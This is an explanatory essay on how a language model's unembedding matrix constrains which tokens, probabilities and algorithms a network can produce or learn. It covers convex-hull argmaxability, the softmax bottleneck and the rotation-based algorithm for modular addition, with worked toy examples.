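# How the Unembedding Shapes the Algorithms a Neural Network Learns

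## What the unembedding does

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. One matrix, the embedding, turns each input token into a vector. A stack of layers transforms that vector, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the result into one score per token. The unembedding holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the token whose vector best matches the network's final vector gets the highest score. Small networks that sort inputs into classes end the same way, with one vector per class.

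Vocabularies typically have 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and vectors have 768 to 8,192 numbers (Guha, 2026, *Representational Capacity*), so the unembedding has far more rows than columns. The layers can affect the prediction only by changing how their final output compares with each token's vector. This is the reason to suspect that the arrangement of the token vectors affects which computation the layers learn.

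### From token to probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at a single position. Take a token t. The embedding matrix W_E supplies its vector, and this is the starting value x₀. Each layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. In the common "pre-norm" design, which *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) writes out, layer ℓ computes

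xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(norm(xₗ₋₁)),

where Fₗ is the attention or MLP computation and norm rescales its input to a standard size. After the last layer comes a final normalization. The usual one today is RMSNorm, which divides the vector x by the root mean square of its d coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain g:

h = g · x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), where the subscripts here number coordinates.

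The vector h is the final hidden state. The unembedding W_U has a row u_y for each token y, and the score of y, its logit, is the inner product z_y = u_y · h. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_v), summed over all tokens v.

A toy model with two dimensions illustrates the steps from embedding to logits. Its three tokens, "the", "cat" and "sat", have unembedding vectors (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). The text so far ends in "cat", whose embedding is (1, −3). The attention layer adds (4, 2) and the MLP layer adds (2, 2), so the stream ends at (7, 1), whose root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. Dividing by 5, with all gains equal to 1, gives the final hidden state (1.4, 0.2). Because the stream is a sum, each logit is the sum of contributions from the embedding, the attention layer and the MLP layer.

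| Part of the stream | Vector | Divided by 5 | Logit of "the" | Logit of "cat" | Logit of "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "cat" | (1, −3) | (0.2, −0.6) | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Attention layer | (4, 2) | (0.8, 0.4) | −0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| MLP layer | (2, 2) | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | −1.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

Softmax gives "the" a probability of 0.04, "cat" 0.14 and "sat" 0.82.

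The top row of the table is the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through any layer. Only the current token is available on this path, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, it can affect only bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Despite its name, the unembedding need not undo the embedding, because it scores the next token, which is seldom the same as the current one.

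The ratio of two tokens' softmax probabilities is exp(z_y − z_v), so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U shifts every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some small networks compare vectors using a rule other than the inner product, so "readout" here means the unembedding together with its comparison rule. A cosine readout divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. A distance readout scores y by −|h − u_y|², which equals 2 u_y · h − |u_y|² − |h|². The last term is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, so a distance readout amounts to an inner product with a penalty on long unembedding vectors.

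### Reading the stream early

Every layer writes into the same stream, so an observer can apply the final normalization and the unembedding before the last layer has run. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) named this technique the logit lens. In the toy model, the lens gives "sat" a probability of 0.08 when applied to the embedding alone, 0.66 after the attention layer, and 0.82 after the last layer.

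The lens assumes that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as the final one, which nostalgebraist recognized as a problem. A network that rotated its vectors arbitrarily at each layer could perform the same computation while the lens returned nonsense. A standard transformer cannot quite do this, because its skip connection passes the old vector on unrotated. *Gathered, Not Admitted* makes a similar point about rescaling. Multiplying the vectors by a factor that varies with depth preserves the function, but requires a multiplier on the skip path that the standard architecture lacks. Layers can still store information in directions that only later layers translate into logits. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) describes both the original lens and the tuned lens, which partly accounts for this by learning a separate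 linear map and offset for each layer and applying them before the unembedding.

### One matrix or two

The embedding and the unembedding each hold one vector per token, usually of the same length, so a model can use a single matrix for both. Such a model is called tied, and one that learns two separate matrices is called untied. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) and *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* (Inan, Khosravi and Socher, 2016) independently proposed tying as a general method for recurrent networks, the type of language model that preceded transformers. Tying is attractive partly because it saves parameters, especially in small models. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, which is untied, compared with about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-2 and Gemma are tied, while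 Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion up.

Inan and colleagues supported their proposal with an argument that applies more widely. Suppose the output matrix a network would have learned equals the embedding matrix times some square matrix A. Then the network can use the embedding matrix as its output matrix, apply A to its hidden state first, and produce the same logits. This works only if the layers before the output are flexible enough to apply A, which they may not be in a network of fixed size.

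### The freedom to change coordinates

In an untied model, the same compensating change works for any invertible matrix A. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, multiply u_y by A and h by the inverse transpose of A, which leaves their inner product unchanged. The training loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so the loss alone does not determine A.

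In the toy model, let A send (a, b) to (a + b, b). The vectors for "the", "cat" and "sat" become (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (2, 1), and the hidden state becomes (1.4, −1.2). The logits are still −1.4, −0.2 and 1.6, but the angle between "the" and "cat" has changed from 90 to 45 degrees, and the vector for "cat" has grown by a factor of √2. Someone who reads the angle as a measure of similarity in meaning would therefore reach two different conclusions about the same function.

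An invertible change of coordinates A leaves the rank of the unembedding unchanged, and rank helps determine which outputs a model can produce. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Rank and span are preserved by any invertible change, cosines only by rotations and uniform rescaling, and lengths only by rotations and other distance-preserving maps. Park and colleagues construct a measure of angle that A does not change. They weight the inner product by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, and because the covariance changes along with the vectors, the result stays the same. They acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing this inner product over the others that meet their requirements.

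Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) show in *All or None* that if two models of equal dimension give identical next-token probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their final hidden states, provided that in each model both the hidden states and the differences between unembedding vectors span the whole space. If this spanning condition fails, the map covers only the part of the space that affects the inner products, and the rest of the hidden state can differ in any way. The result does not limit in this way how earlier layers compute the final hidden states.

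### What pins the geometry down

The substitution above treats the network as a black box that can output any hidden state. A real transformer ends in a normalization, which removes most of the freedom to make such substitutions. Without gains, RMSNorm in two dimensions always returns a vector of squared length 2. The original hidden state (1.4, 0.2) satisfies this, but the transformed one, (1.4, −1.2), has squared length 3.4, so RMSNorm could not have produced it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) states the general fact that normalization commutes with orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) but not, in general, with other invertible ones. Rotations keep all lengths and angles. *ARO* (2026) explains that preserving the network's function exactly requires the same rotation in the embedding, every layer and the unembedding.

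The learned gains make the angles between the rows of W_U ambiguous, because doubling one gain and halving the matching column changes those angles without changing any logit. An analyst can remove this ambiguity by multiplying the gains into the unembedding before measuring. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the matrix after an RMSNorm can always absorb them. LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so LayerNorm does not permit every rotation, although *SliceGPT* (2024) shows how to convert such a network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. Once the gains are folded in, and if the hidden states vary enough to probe every direction, the function the network computes determines the lengths and angles of differences between unembedding vectors.

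Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, can favor one setting of the weights over another with the same loss. An invertible change of coordinates that leaves the loss unchanged generally changes the sum of squares, though a rotation does not. Adding the same vector to every row also leaves the loss unchanged, but the sum of squares is smallest when the rows average to zero, so weight decay determines that vector.

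The optimizer matters even where no penalty applies. In plain gradient descent, a step on one example changes row u_y by an amount proportional to h (Press and Wolf), so it changes the logit z_y on that example by an amount proportional to |h|². In the toy model, |h|² is 2 in the original coordinates and 3.4 in the transformed ones. Two readouts that agree on every logit therefore learn from the same example at speeds that differ by a factor of 1.7.

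Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, studies pairs of matrices inside attention and MLP layers where multiplying one matrix by c and dividing its partner by c leaves the network's function unchanged. He proves that no standard optimizer keeps the original and rescaled networks equivalent when they train with the same learning rate. His smallest example is a product of two weights, ab. Adam, the most widely used family of optimizers, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the weight's size. A first step that lowers each weight by 0.01 takes the product from 1 to 0.980 if the weights start at (1, 1), but to 0.899 if they start at (10, 0.1).

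Adam breaks the symmetry under rotation too, because it normalizes each coordinate of the gradient separately. Plain gradient descent preserves the symmetry, so rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same model as ordinary training, as *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains. Individual coordinates carry special significance in trained transformers even where the architecture gives them none, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed this to Adam in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

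Tying the embedding and unembedding also constrains their geometry. Applying a matrix A to the shared token vectors changes the direct path's contribution for tokens y and t from u_y · u_t to (A u_y) · (A u_t). These are equal for all pairs only when A preserves inner products.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular matrix and that its angles are facts about it. They rightly conclude that anyone making a claim about more than that one training run has to show that the geometry recurs across runs.

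### Algorithms, and three ways to constrain them

A neural network's algorithm is the set of intermediate variables it computes and the steps that lead from one to the next. Elhage and colleagues compare recovering these steps from a trained transformer to turning a compiled program back into source code. Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still use different algorithms. For example, to decide whether a number is divisible by six, one network might test for divisibility by two and by three and combine the answers, while another computes the remainder on division by six and checks whether it is zero. A change of coordinates doesn't change the algorithm, because it only re-describes the same variables. If the unembedding shapes the algorithm, it must do so in some other way, and "constrain" can refer to three such ways.

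A readout can make some results impossible. If we add a fourth token, "mat", to the toy model with unembedding vector (0, 0), its logit is always 0. The other three vectors sum to zero, so their logits do too, and the largest of them is never below 0. No algorithm that ends in this readout can therefore make "mat" the single most likely token, whatever hidden state it computes. A limit like this has to be proved, and more data or a better optimizer would not remove it.

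In other cases, suitable weights exist but training does not find them. This can happen in a small classifier with no normalization or biases if the unembedding and the weights that produce the final hidden state all start at zero. The final hidden state is then zero for every input. The gradient for the unembedding is proportional to the hidden state, and the gradient for the hidden state is proportional to the unembedding, so both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. Random initialization avoids this problem. What training fails to find always depends on the initialization, the optimizer and the length of the run.

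Finally, training may favor one algorithm even when it could reach several. Suppose that two intermediate variables each suffice for the right answer, that the last layer receives them at equal strength on separate coordinates, and that a frozen unembedding gives one coordinate a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.1. To produce the same logit from the variable with the smaller unembedding weight, the last layer needs a weight ten times as large, which makes the weight decay penalty a hundred times as large. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but training with weight decay will tend towards the one with the smaller penalty, and a different frozen unembedding could reverse the preference. If a network learns another algorithm after someone changes its unembedding, that supports the claim that the unembedding affects which algorithm training favors, but it does not by itself show that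 the original algorithm had become impossible or out of reach.

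## Which tokens and probabilities a linear readout can produce

In the toy model, no hidden state could give the token "mat" the highest logit. A simple geometric condition determines which tokens have this limitation. The limitation matters most under greedy decoding, where a model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Models that sample are also limited in a related way, because a readout with few dimensions cannot set the probabilities of many tokens independently.

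### Corners of the hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For pins in a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Suppose the vector of token t lies in the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors. Then u_t is a weighted average of those vectors, u_t = Σ λ_v u_v, with weights λ_v that are never negative and sum to 1. Taking the inner product with any hidden state h gives

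z_t = Σ λ_v z_v.

If the vector for a token t is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some other token always scores at least as high as t. For example, the vector for "mat" is the average of the other three, with a weight of one third on each.

If token t's unembedding vector u_t lies outside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, a hyperplane separates it from them. A hidden state perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing towards u_t's side, gives t the highest logit. So without biases, a token is argmaxable exactly when its vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the vectors and no other token has the same vector. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, credit the hull condition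 to Demeter and colleagues (2020).

Distinct vectors of equal length r all pass this test. Setting h = u_t gives token t a logit of r² and every other token a smaller logit, equal to r² times the cosine of the angle between its vector and u_t. By the same argument, the longest vector in any set is a corner. Adding the same vector to every row changes no probability, so any chosen point can be moved to the origin, and the vector farthest from that point is therefore also a corner.

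RMSNorm does not change which tokens are argmaxable. Without biases, only the direction of h affects the ranking, and non-zero gains only rescale the coordinates, so corners of the hull remain corners. LayerNorm can change which tokens are argmaxable, because subtracting the mean confines the normalized vectors to d − 1 dimensions, and a corner of the full hull can end up inside the hull when the unembedding vectors are projected onto that smaller space. LayerNorm's learned offset can also change which tokens are argmaxable, because it acts as a set of logit biases.

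### Naming an integer

Suppose a network has to output an integer from 0 to N, and the unembedding vector for each integer n is n·u, so the vectors lie on a line. The logit for n is then z_n = n(u · h), which increases with n if u · h is positive and decreases if it is negative. Whatever algorithm computes h, only 0 or N can have the single highest logit. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the convex hull of points on a line is a segment, whose only corners are its two endpoints.

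A second coordinate solves the problem. Give the integer n the vector (n, −n²/2), which places the integers on a parabola and makes each of them a corner. For the hidden state (s, 1),

z_n = ns − n²/2 = s²/2 − (n − s)²/2.

The term s²/2 is the same for every integer, so the integer nearest to s gets the highest logit. If s is 7, the logits of 6, 7 and 8 are 24, 24.5 and 24. Multiplying the hidden state by β makes the probabilities proportional to exp(−β(n − s)²/2), a bell curve centred on s. The integer 7 gets a probability of about 0.40 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 10.

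If the readout has biases, the vectors can lie on a line. Vectors n·u, each with a bias of −n²/2, produce the same logits, as does a distance readout up to scale. The vectors can also lie on a circle, with integer n at the angle θ_n = 2πn/(N + 1) and the vector (cos θ_n, sin θ_n). These vectors all have length 1, so a hidden state at angle φ gives the highest logit to the integer whose angle is nearest to φ.

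A linear readout limits how a network can store its answer. Suppose the network holds a sum s as a single magnitude, so that h = s·a for some fixed vector a. Without biases, every logit is s(u_n · a), so the ranking of tokens is the same for all positive s, whatever the unembedding. Before a linear readout can produce the right token for each sum, the network has to add a constant coordinate or a bias, or place the sums along a curve. If it adds a constant vector c, so that h = s·a + c, each logit becomes a straight line in s with its own slope and intercept, and different tokens can rank first as s grows.

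RMSNorm maps every positive multiple of a to essentially the same vector, which erases the magnitude, and a bias on the logits can't restore it. The constant therefore has to enter the residual stream before normalization, where a bias in an earlier layer can supply it. RMSNorm keeps the direction of (s, 1), so the correct integer still has the highest logit, but at s = 100 its lead over its neighbours falls from 0.5 to 0.007. Confident answers then require much larger unembedding vectors or gains.

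A circular readout can also produce every integer, but it needs different final variables from the layers, namely the cosine and sine of an angle. If the network represents its sum as a magnitude, some layer has to convert it into these values, which is a non-linear step. A network that represents its numbers as angles from the start can skip this conversion.

### Cells in hidden space

The unembedding divides the space of hidden states into cells, one for each argmaxable token, and greedy decoding picks the token whose cell contains h. Two tokens t and v tie where (u_t − u_v) · h + b_t − b_v = 0, where b_t and b_v are their biases, if any. This boundary is flat, so every cell is convex.

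Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe the division exactly. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. A Laguerre–Voronoi diagram subtracts a weight from each squared distance first, so a centre with a large weight gets a larger cell. For an unembedding, the centre of token t is u_t/2 and its weight is b_t + |u_t|²/4. Expanding the square shows why:

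|h − u_t/2|² − |u_t|²/4 − b_t = |h|² − (u_t · h + b_t).

Since |h|² is the same for every token, the token with the highest logit has the smallest weighted distance, so an unargmaxable token has an empty cell. The diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram only if all the weights are equal. Most large language models have no output biases, but their unembedding vectors vary in length, so the weights vary.

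A cell's centre can lie outside the cell. In the example with integers on a line and biases of −n²/2, the cell of an integer n between 1 and N − 1 runs from n − ½ to n + ½, but its centre is at n/2. The centre for 2 is therefore at 1, in the middle of the cell for 1, so a hidden state there produces 1. Ma and Wolfinger also define a concept as a cell, so that "dog" means all the hidden states that produce the token "dog". The theorem does not depend on this proposed use of the word "concept".

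Without biases, each cell is a cone that extends from the origin without end. Biases can create bounded cells, as they do for the integers between 0 and N. Grivas and colleagues point out that the hidden state's magnitude then matters as well as its direction, and that the earlier layers may be unable to produce a hidden state in some cells.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows some of the cells of Qwen-2 0.5B, a small language model, on a plane through its final hidden states for three prompts: "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future". These states fall in the cells of "jumps", "www" and the comma.

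Because the cells are convex, the choice of outputs affects how much the layers have to compute. If two hidden states produce the same token, every point between them does too. Suppose a small network without normalization has the final hidden state (s, 1) and must output whether s is even or odd. If the states for 0 and 2 both produce "even", the state for 1 does too, because it lies halfway between them. No choice of two unembedding vectors and biases avoids this, so the layers have to compute the parity. The parabola readout, however, can output s from the same hidden state with no further computation.

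### How often trained models lose a token

The hull condition determines which tokens a readout excludes, but not how often training produces such a readout. Grivas and colleagues began by counting the possible rankings. Four tokens in two dimensions form six pairs, and the tokens in each pair tie along a line through the origin. The six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, so only 12 of the 24 rankings can occur. In general position, the number of possible rankings depends on the number of tokens, the dimension and whether there are biases, while the vectors determine which rankings are possible. In the toy model, "mat" comes first in none of the 12. All rankings become possible once the dimension reaches one less than the number of tokens, but the dimension of any ordinary language model is far smaller than that.

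The test for whether a token t is argmaxable searched for a hidden state h that gives t the highest score, since finding one proves that it is. The search started from h = u_t and, whenever another token scored higher, reflected h across the boundary where that token and t tie. If 2,500 reflections failed to find a suitable hidden state, a linear programme either found one or proved that none exists with every coordinate between −100 and 100.

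The test covered 150 public models. The seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, had no unargmaxable tokens, and the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had some, all from a group of 32 Helsinki models with 512 dimensions and output biases. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or junk strings. Only two, "erecti" and a form of the Russian word for "preliminary", were word stems. Both were rare by-products of tokenization, and the models could spell the same words with other tokens.

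Low dimension alone does not explain the Helsinki results, because Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable classes above about 30 dimensions with random weights and 10,000 classes. Training must have moved some rare tokens into the interior. Training can also produce very different arrangements from one run to the next. Among Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their random seeds, three needed the linear programme for 8, 3 and 366 tokens, although all their tokens were argmaxable.

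These measurements only cover models from 2022 and earlier, but *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) still cites them as evidence that the problem is rare. The problem should be less likely in larger models, because a point in the interior of a d-dimensional hull needs at least d + 1 other points around it, which means thousands of token vectors in a current model. Training could still produce such an arrangement, and only a test of the particular matrix can rule it out.

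### Probabilities that move together

A model that samples its output, or that trains on the probabilities of real text, needs accurate probabilities as well as the right token ranked first. The logits for C contexts form a table with one row per context and one column for each of V tokens. This table is the product of a C × d matrix of hidden states and a d × V matrix of unembedding vectors, so its rank is at most d. Log-softmax turns the logits into log-probabilities by subtracting one number from each row, the logarithm of the sum of that row's exponentiated logits. This raises the rank by at most one, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

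Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that if the table of true log-probabilities has rank above d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its layers are. They called this limit the softmax bottleneck. The argument assumes every true probability is positive, since zero has no logarithm.

In the toy model with "mat" included, d is 2 and the log-probabilities of the four tokens have rank at most 3, so the same linear equation links them in every context. The logit of "mat" is the average of the other three logits, so its probability is always the geometric mean of the other three probabilities. At the original hidden state, (1.4, 0.2), "the", "cat", "sat" and "mat" have probabilities 0.035, 0.117, 0.706 and 0.142, and the geometric mean of the first three is 0.142. No hidden state can give "sat" 0.6,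 "mat" 0.3 and the other two 0.05 each, because the geometric mean of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05 is 0.11, not 0.3. A model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions has at least 49,231 independent equations of this kind.

Whether these constraints do much harm depends on how closely real text fits them. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the table for natural language has high rank. Grivas and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Yang's group found that the low-rank constraint worsened language models' predictions, while Sainath and colleagues (2013) found that a low-rank output layer cut a speech recognizer's parameters by 30 to 50% without increasing word errors.

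Chang and McCallum (2022) found a case that is easier to picture, which *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (2023) retells. Unembedding vectors do not change with context, and words with related meanings tend to get related vectors. Suppose that "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form an exact parallelogram, with

u_king + u_woman = u_queen + u_man.

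The logits then satisfy z_king + z_woman = z_queen + z_man for every hidden state, so at least one of "queen" and "man" must score no lower than the average of "king" and "woman". Suppose a sentence could continue with either "king" or "woman" but with neither of the other two. The logit equation implies that p_king · p_woman = p_queen · p_man. If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, "queen" and "man" together get at least as much probability as they do, so "king" and "woman" can have at most 0.25 each. The same equation allows "king" and "queen" to have nearly 0.5 each, because "woman" and "man" can both be unlikely.

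The parallelogram in a trained model is only approximate, so ranking both "king" and "woman" above "queen" and "man" is difficult rather than impossible. Let e be the error, u_king + u_woman − u_queen − u_man. To put "king" and "woman" 5 logits above the other two, e · h must equal 10. If e has length 0.2, h must have a length of at least 50. RMSNorm without gains fixes the length of h at √d, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Most of the hidden state would then have to point along e, leaving little of it to raise "king" and "woman" above the rest of the vocabulary.

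### Getting the likeliest tokens right

The parallelogram also shows when several tokens can share nearly all the probability. An edge joins "king" and "queen", and some hidden state perpendicular to that edge gives them equal logits and every other token a lower one. Lengthening this hidden state drives the probability of the other tokens towards zero. "King" and "woman" are at opposite corners, and the line between them crosses the line between "queen" and "man", so no hidden state can give both "king" and "woman" higher logits than both "queen" and "man".

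The same holds in any dimension. A set of tokens can share nearly all the probability in fixed proportions only if their vectors are the corners of a face of the hull. A face is the part of the hull that a hyperplane touches when the rest of the hull lies on one side of it. The smallest face is a single corner, which gives the earlier condition for one token. If no vector in the set is a combination of the others with weights summing to 1, the tokens can split the probability in any proportions. Such a set has at most d members, so no readout can give more than d tokens arbitrary proportions while suppressing the rest.

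Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a randomly initialized unembedding can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. They support this with experiments on random and trained matrices, and they also derive upper limits on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. Given these results, they question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

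*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a forum post, explains the idea behind the proof. Suppose we choose m tokens at random and find the shortest hidden state that gives each of them a logit of exactly 1. If the entries of the unembedding are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the squared length of this hidden state is about m/(d − m), and the logits of the other tokens scatter around zero with that variance. The largest of V such logits is roughly √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero, so the chosen tokens have the highest logits as long as m is below about d/(1 + 2 ln V). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this limit is about 34 chosen tokens at 768 dimensions and 180 at 4,096. Lengthening the hidden state lowers the probabilities of the other tokens, and a small correction to it sets the relative probabilities of the chosen ones.

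Two dimensions are enough to represent the likeliest token and its probability, as Godey and Artzi prove in their Proposition A.4. They place all the token vectors at different points on the unit circle and set h = α u_t, where t is the likeliest token. At α = 0, every token has probability 1/V. As α grows, the probability of t approaches 1. The true probability of the likeliest token is always at least 1/V, so some α brings the probability of t arbitrarily close to the true value. This works for every context at once, because each context can have its own t and α.

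The proof assumes exact real numbers. With 50,000 evenly spaced tokens, t's logit exceeds those of its neighbours on the circle by only about 8 × 10⁻⁹ times α. Giving t a probability of 0.99 would require an α of several hundred million, and standard 32-bit arithmetic, with a relative precision of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, could not reliably distinguish their logits. The arrangement also fixes the runners-up, which are always the tokens next to t on the circle. The proposition shows that rank alone does not stop a model from choosing the right token, but this arrangement would be impractical for a real vocabulary.

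This is consistent with the rank limit of Yang and colleagues, which applies to the whole distribution, including tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens. A model can get the probabilities of those unlikely tokens wrong and still be nearly right about the few tokens that matter for most predictions. Rank therefore looks like a weak constraint on ordinary next-token prediction. The parallelogram is a more specific obstacle, because it can affect two tokens that should both have a high probability.

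### Some unembedding, or this one

Under Godey and Artzi's Proposition A.4, every vocabulary has some two-dimensional unembedding that lets each token come first. The toy model also has two dimensions, with only four tokens, but its unembedding keeps "mat" from ever coming first. This is consistent with the proposition, which lets the vectors be chosen freely, whereas in a trained or frozen unembedding they are already fixed. Showing that an algorithm is impossible in two dimensions therefore requires ruling it out for every arrangement of the vectors, while a test such as the linear programme of Grivas and colleagues is enough to show that it is impossible with a particular matrix.

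The theorem about random matrices covers typical matrices and typical sets of tokens, but a trained matrix is not random, and neither are the sets of words that compete to continue a sentence. A random set of tokens will seldom include both "king" and "woman", which belong to the same near-parallelogram. Basri and Jacobs's experiments on trained matrices are therefore better evidence about language models than the theorem.

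Even when an unembedding allows the right hidden state, the layers still have to compute it. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* argues that trained networks are unlikely to compute the hidden state in Basri and Jacobs' proof, since this means inverting a matrix that changes with every set of tokens. In the post's experiment, a small network with one hidden layer learns a different method. Its input is a weighted sum of the vectors for several randomly chosen tokens, and it must give exactly those tokens equal probability. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

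The trained network behaves like a Bloom filter, a data structure that gives each item a few positions in a row of bits. To store a set, the filter switches on the positions of every member. It reports an item as present if all of that item's positions are on, so it never misses a member, but it sometimes reports a non-member as present because the members happen to have switched on all of its positions. In the network, each token has a similar sparse code. Adding the input vectors switches on the positions of all the chosen tokens, at uneven strengths. The hidden layer evens out the strengths, and each token's logit then depends on how many of its positions are on. A token outside the set gets about the same probability as the members if all of its positions are on, and much less if even one is off.

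The codes in the weights from the tokens to the hidden layer match those in the weights from the hidden layer to the logits. In this network, training shaped the arrangement of the outputs and the algorithm together, so they fit each other. The post shows that gradient descent can find a workable solution different from the one in the proof. It does not fully explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal, and it offers no evidence that large language models use the same method. Harder cases, where a solution exists but training doesn't find it, involve the training signal as well as the geometry.

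### From single tokens to whole sequences

The rank limit applies to one next token at a time. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* finds that tables of logits for many prompts and many responses also have low approximate rank across a wide range of modern models. Its method can generate a response to one prompt from a linear combination of the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. The width of the unembedding does not by itself explain the low rank of these tables, because the layers run again after each new token and can produce new hidden states. The finding is about model outputs and does not show how high a rank real text would require.

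A limit on whole sequences also exists, and it has a different cause. Meyer and colleagues count how many sequences a transformer can produce by greedy decoding. They assume that every coordinate of its vectors stays within a radius r and that the model cannot distinguish values closer together than a precision ε. A prompt of m vectors with d coordinates each then has at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

distinguishable versions. Greedy decoding turns each version into one continuation, so the number of possible continuations has the same limit. There are Vⁿ sequences of n tokens. Once n exceeds m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε)/ln V, some of them are out of reach, and beyond that point the share within reach shrinks exponentially with n. With 65,536 distinguishable values per coordinate, 4,096 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, one prompt vector could select any sequence of up to about 4,200 tokens at the very most.

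The count is generous because it allows any vector in the prompt, not just the embeddings of real tokens. In experiments across several architectures and model sizes, the predicted limit was within a factor of ten of the measured one. Meyer and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited prompts, every transformer has a sequence length beyond which it can produce almost none of the possible sequences. They use the cells of the unembedding to define which token comes next, but the limit comes from finite precision and bounded vectors. Even a model in which every token is argmaxable therefore has sequences it cannot produce greedily. Sampling can produce some of them, but never with a probability above one half, because a sequence with a higher probability would have the top-scoring token at every step.

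## Modular addition: what the output layer settles and what it leaves open

In modular addition, the sum a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 gives 1. Researchers have analyzed small networks trained on this task in enough detail to compare the output vectors with the computation that precedes them. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, each with its own embedding, and has to choose one of p output symbols. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, so the network has to learn the structure of the numbers from examples.

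Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. The transformer had 128-dimensional embeddings, 512 MLP neurons, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and no normalization. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Power and colleagues first reported this late generalization, known as grokking, in 2022.

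The delay depends on the training setup. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used 20% of the pairs for p = 97 and notes that with larger fractions, networks generalize without the delay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization such as weight decay. However, in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network to perfect test accuracy on 80% of the pairs without weight decay. Weight decay is therefore not necessary for generalization, at least with that much data.

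### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that their network turns addition into rotation. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The embedding places each number n on a circle, at (cos wn, sin wn). The attention and MLP layers then multiply and combine these coordinates to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

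sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

The output vector for each candidate answer c contains (cos wc, sin wc). Its inner product with the two computed values is

cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c).

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c. The network computes this value on five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the results.

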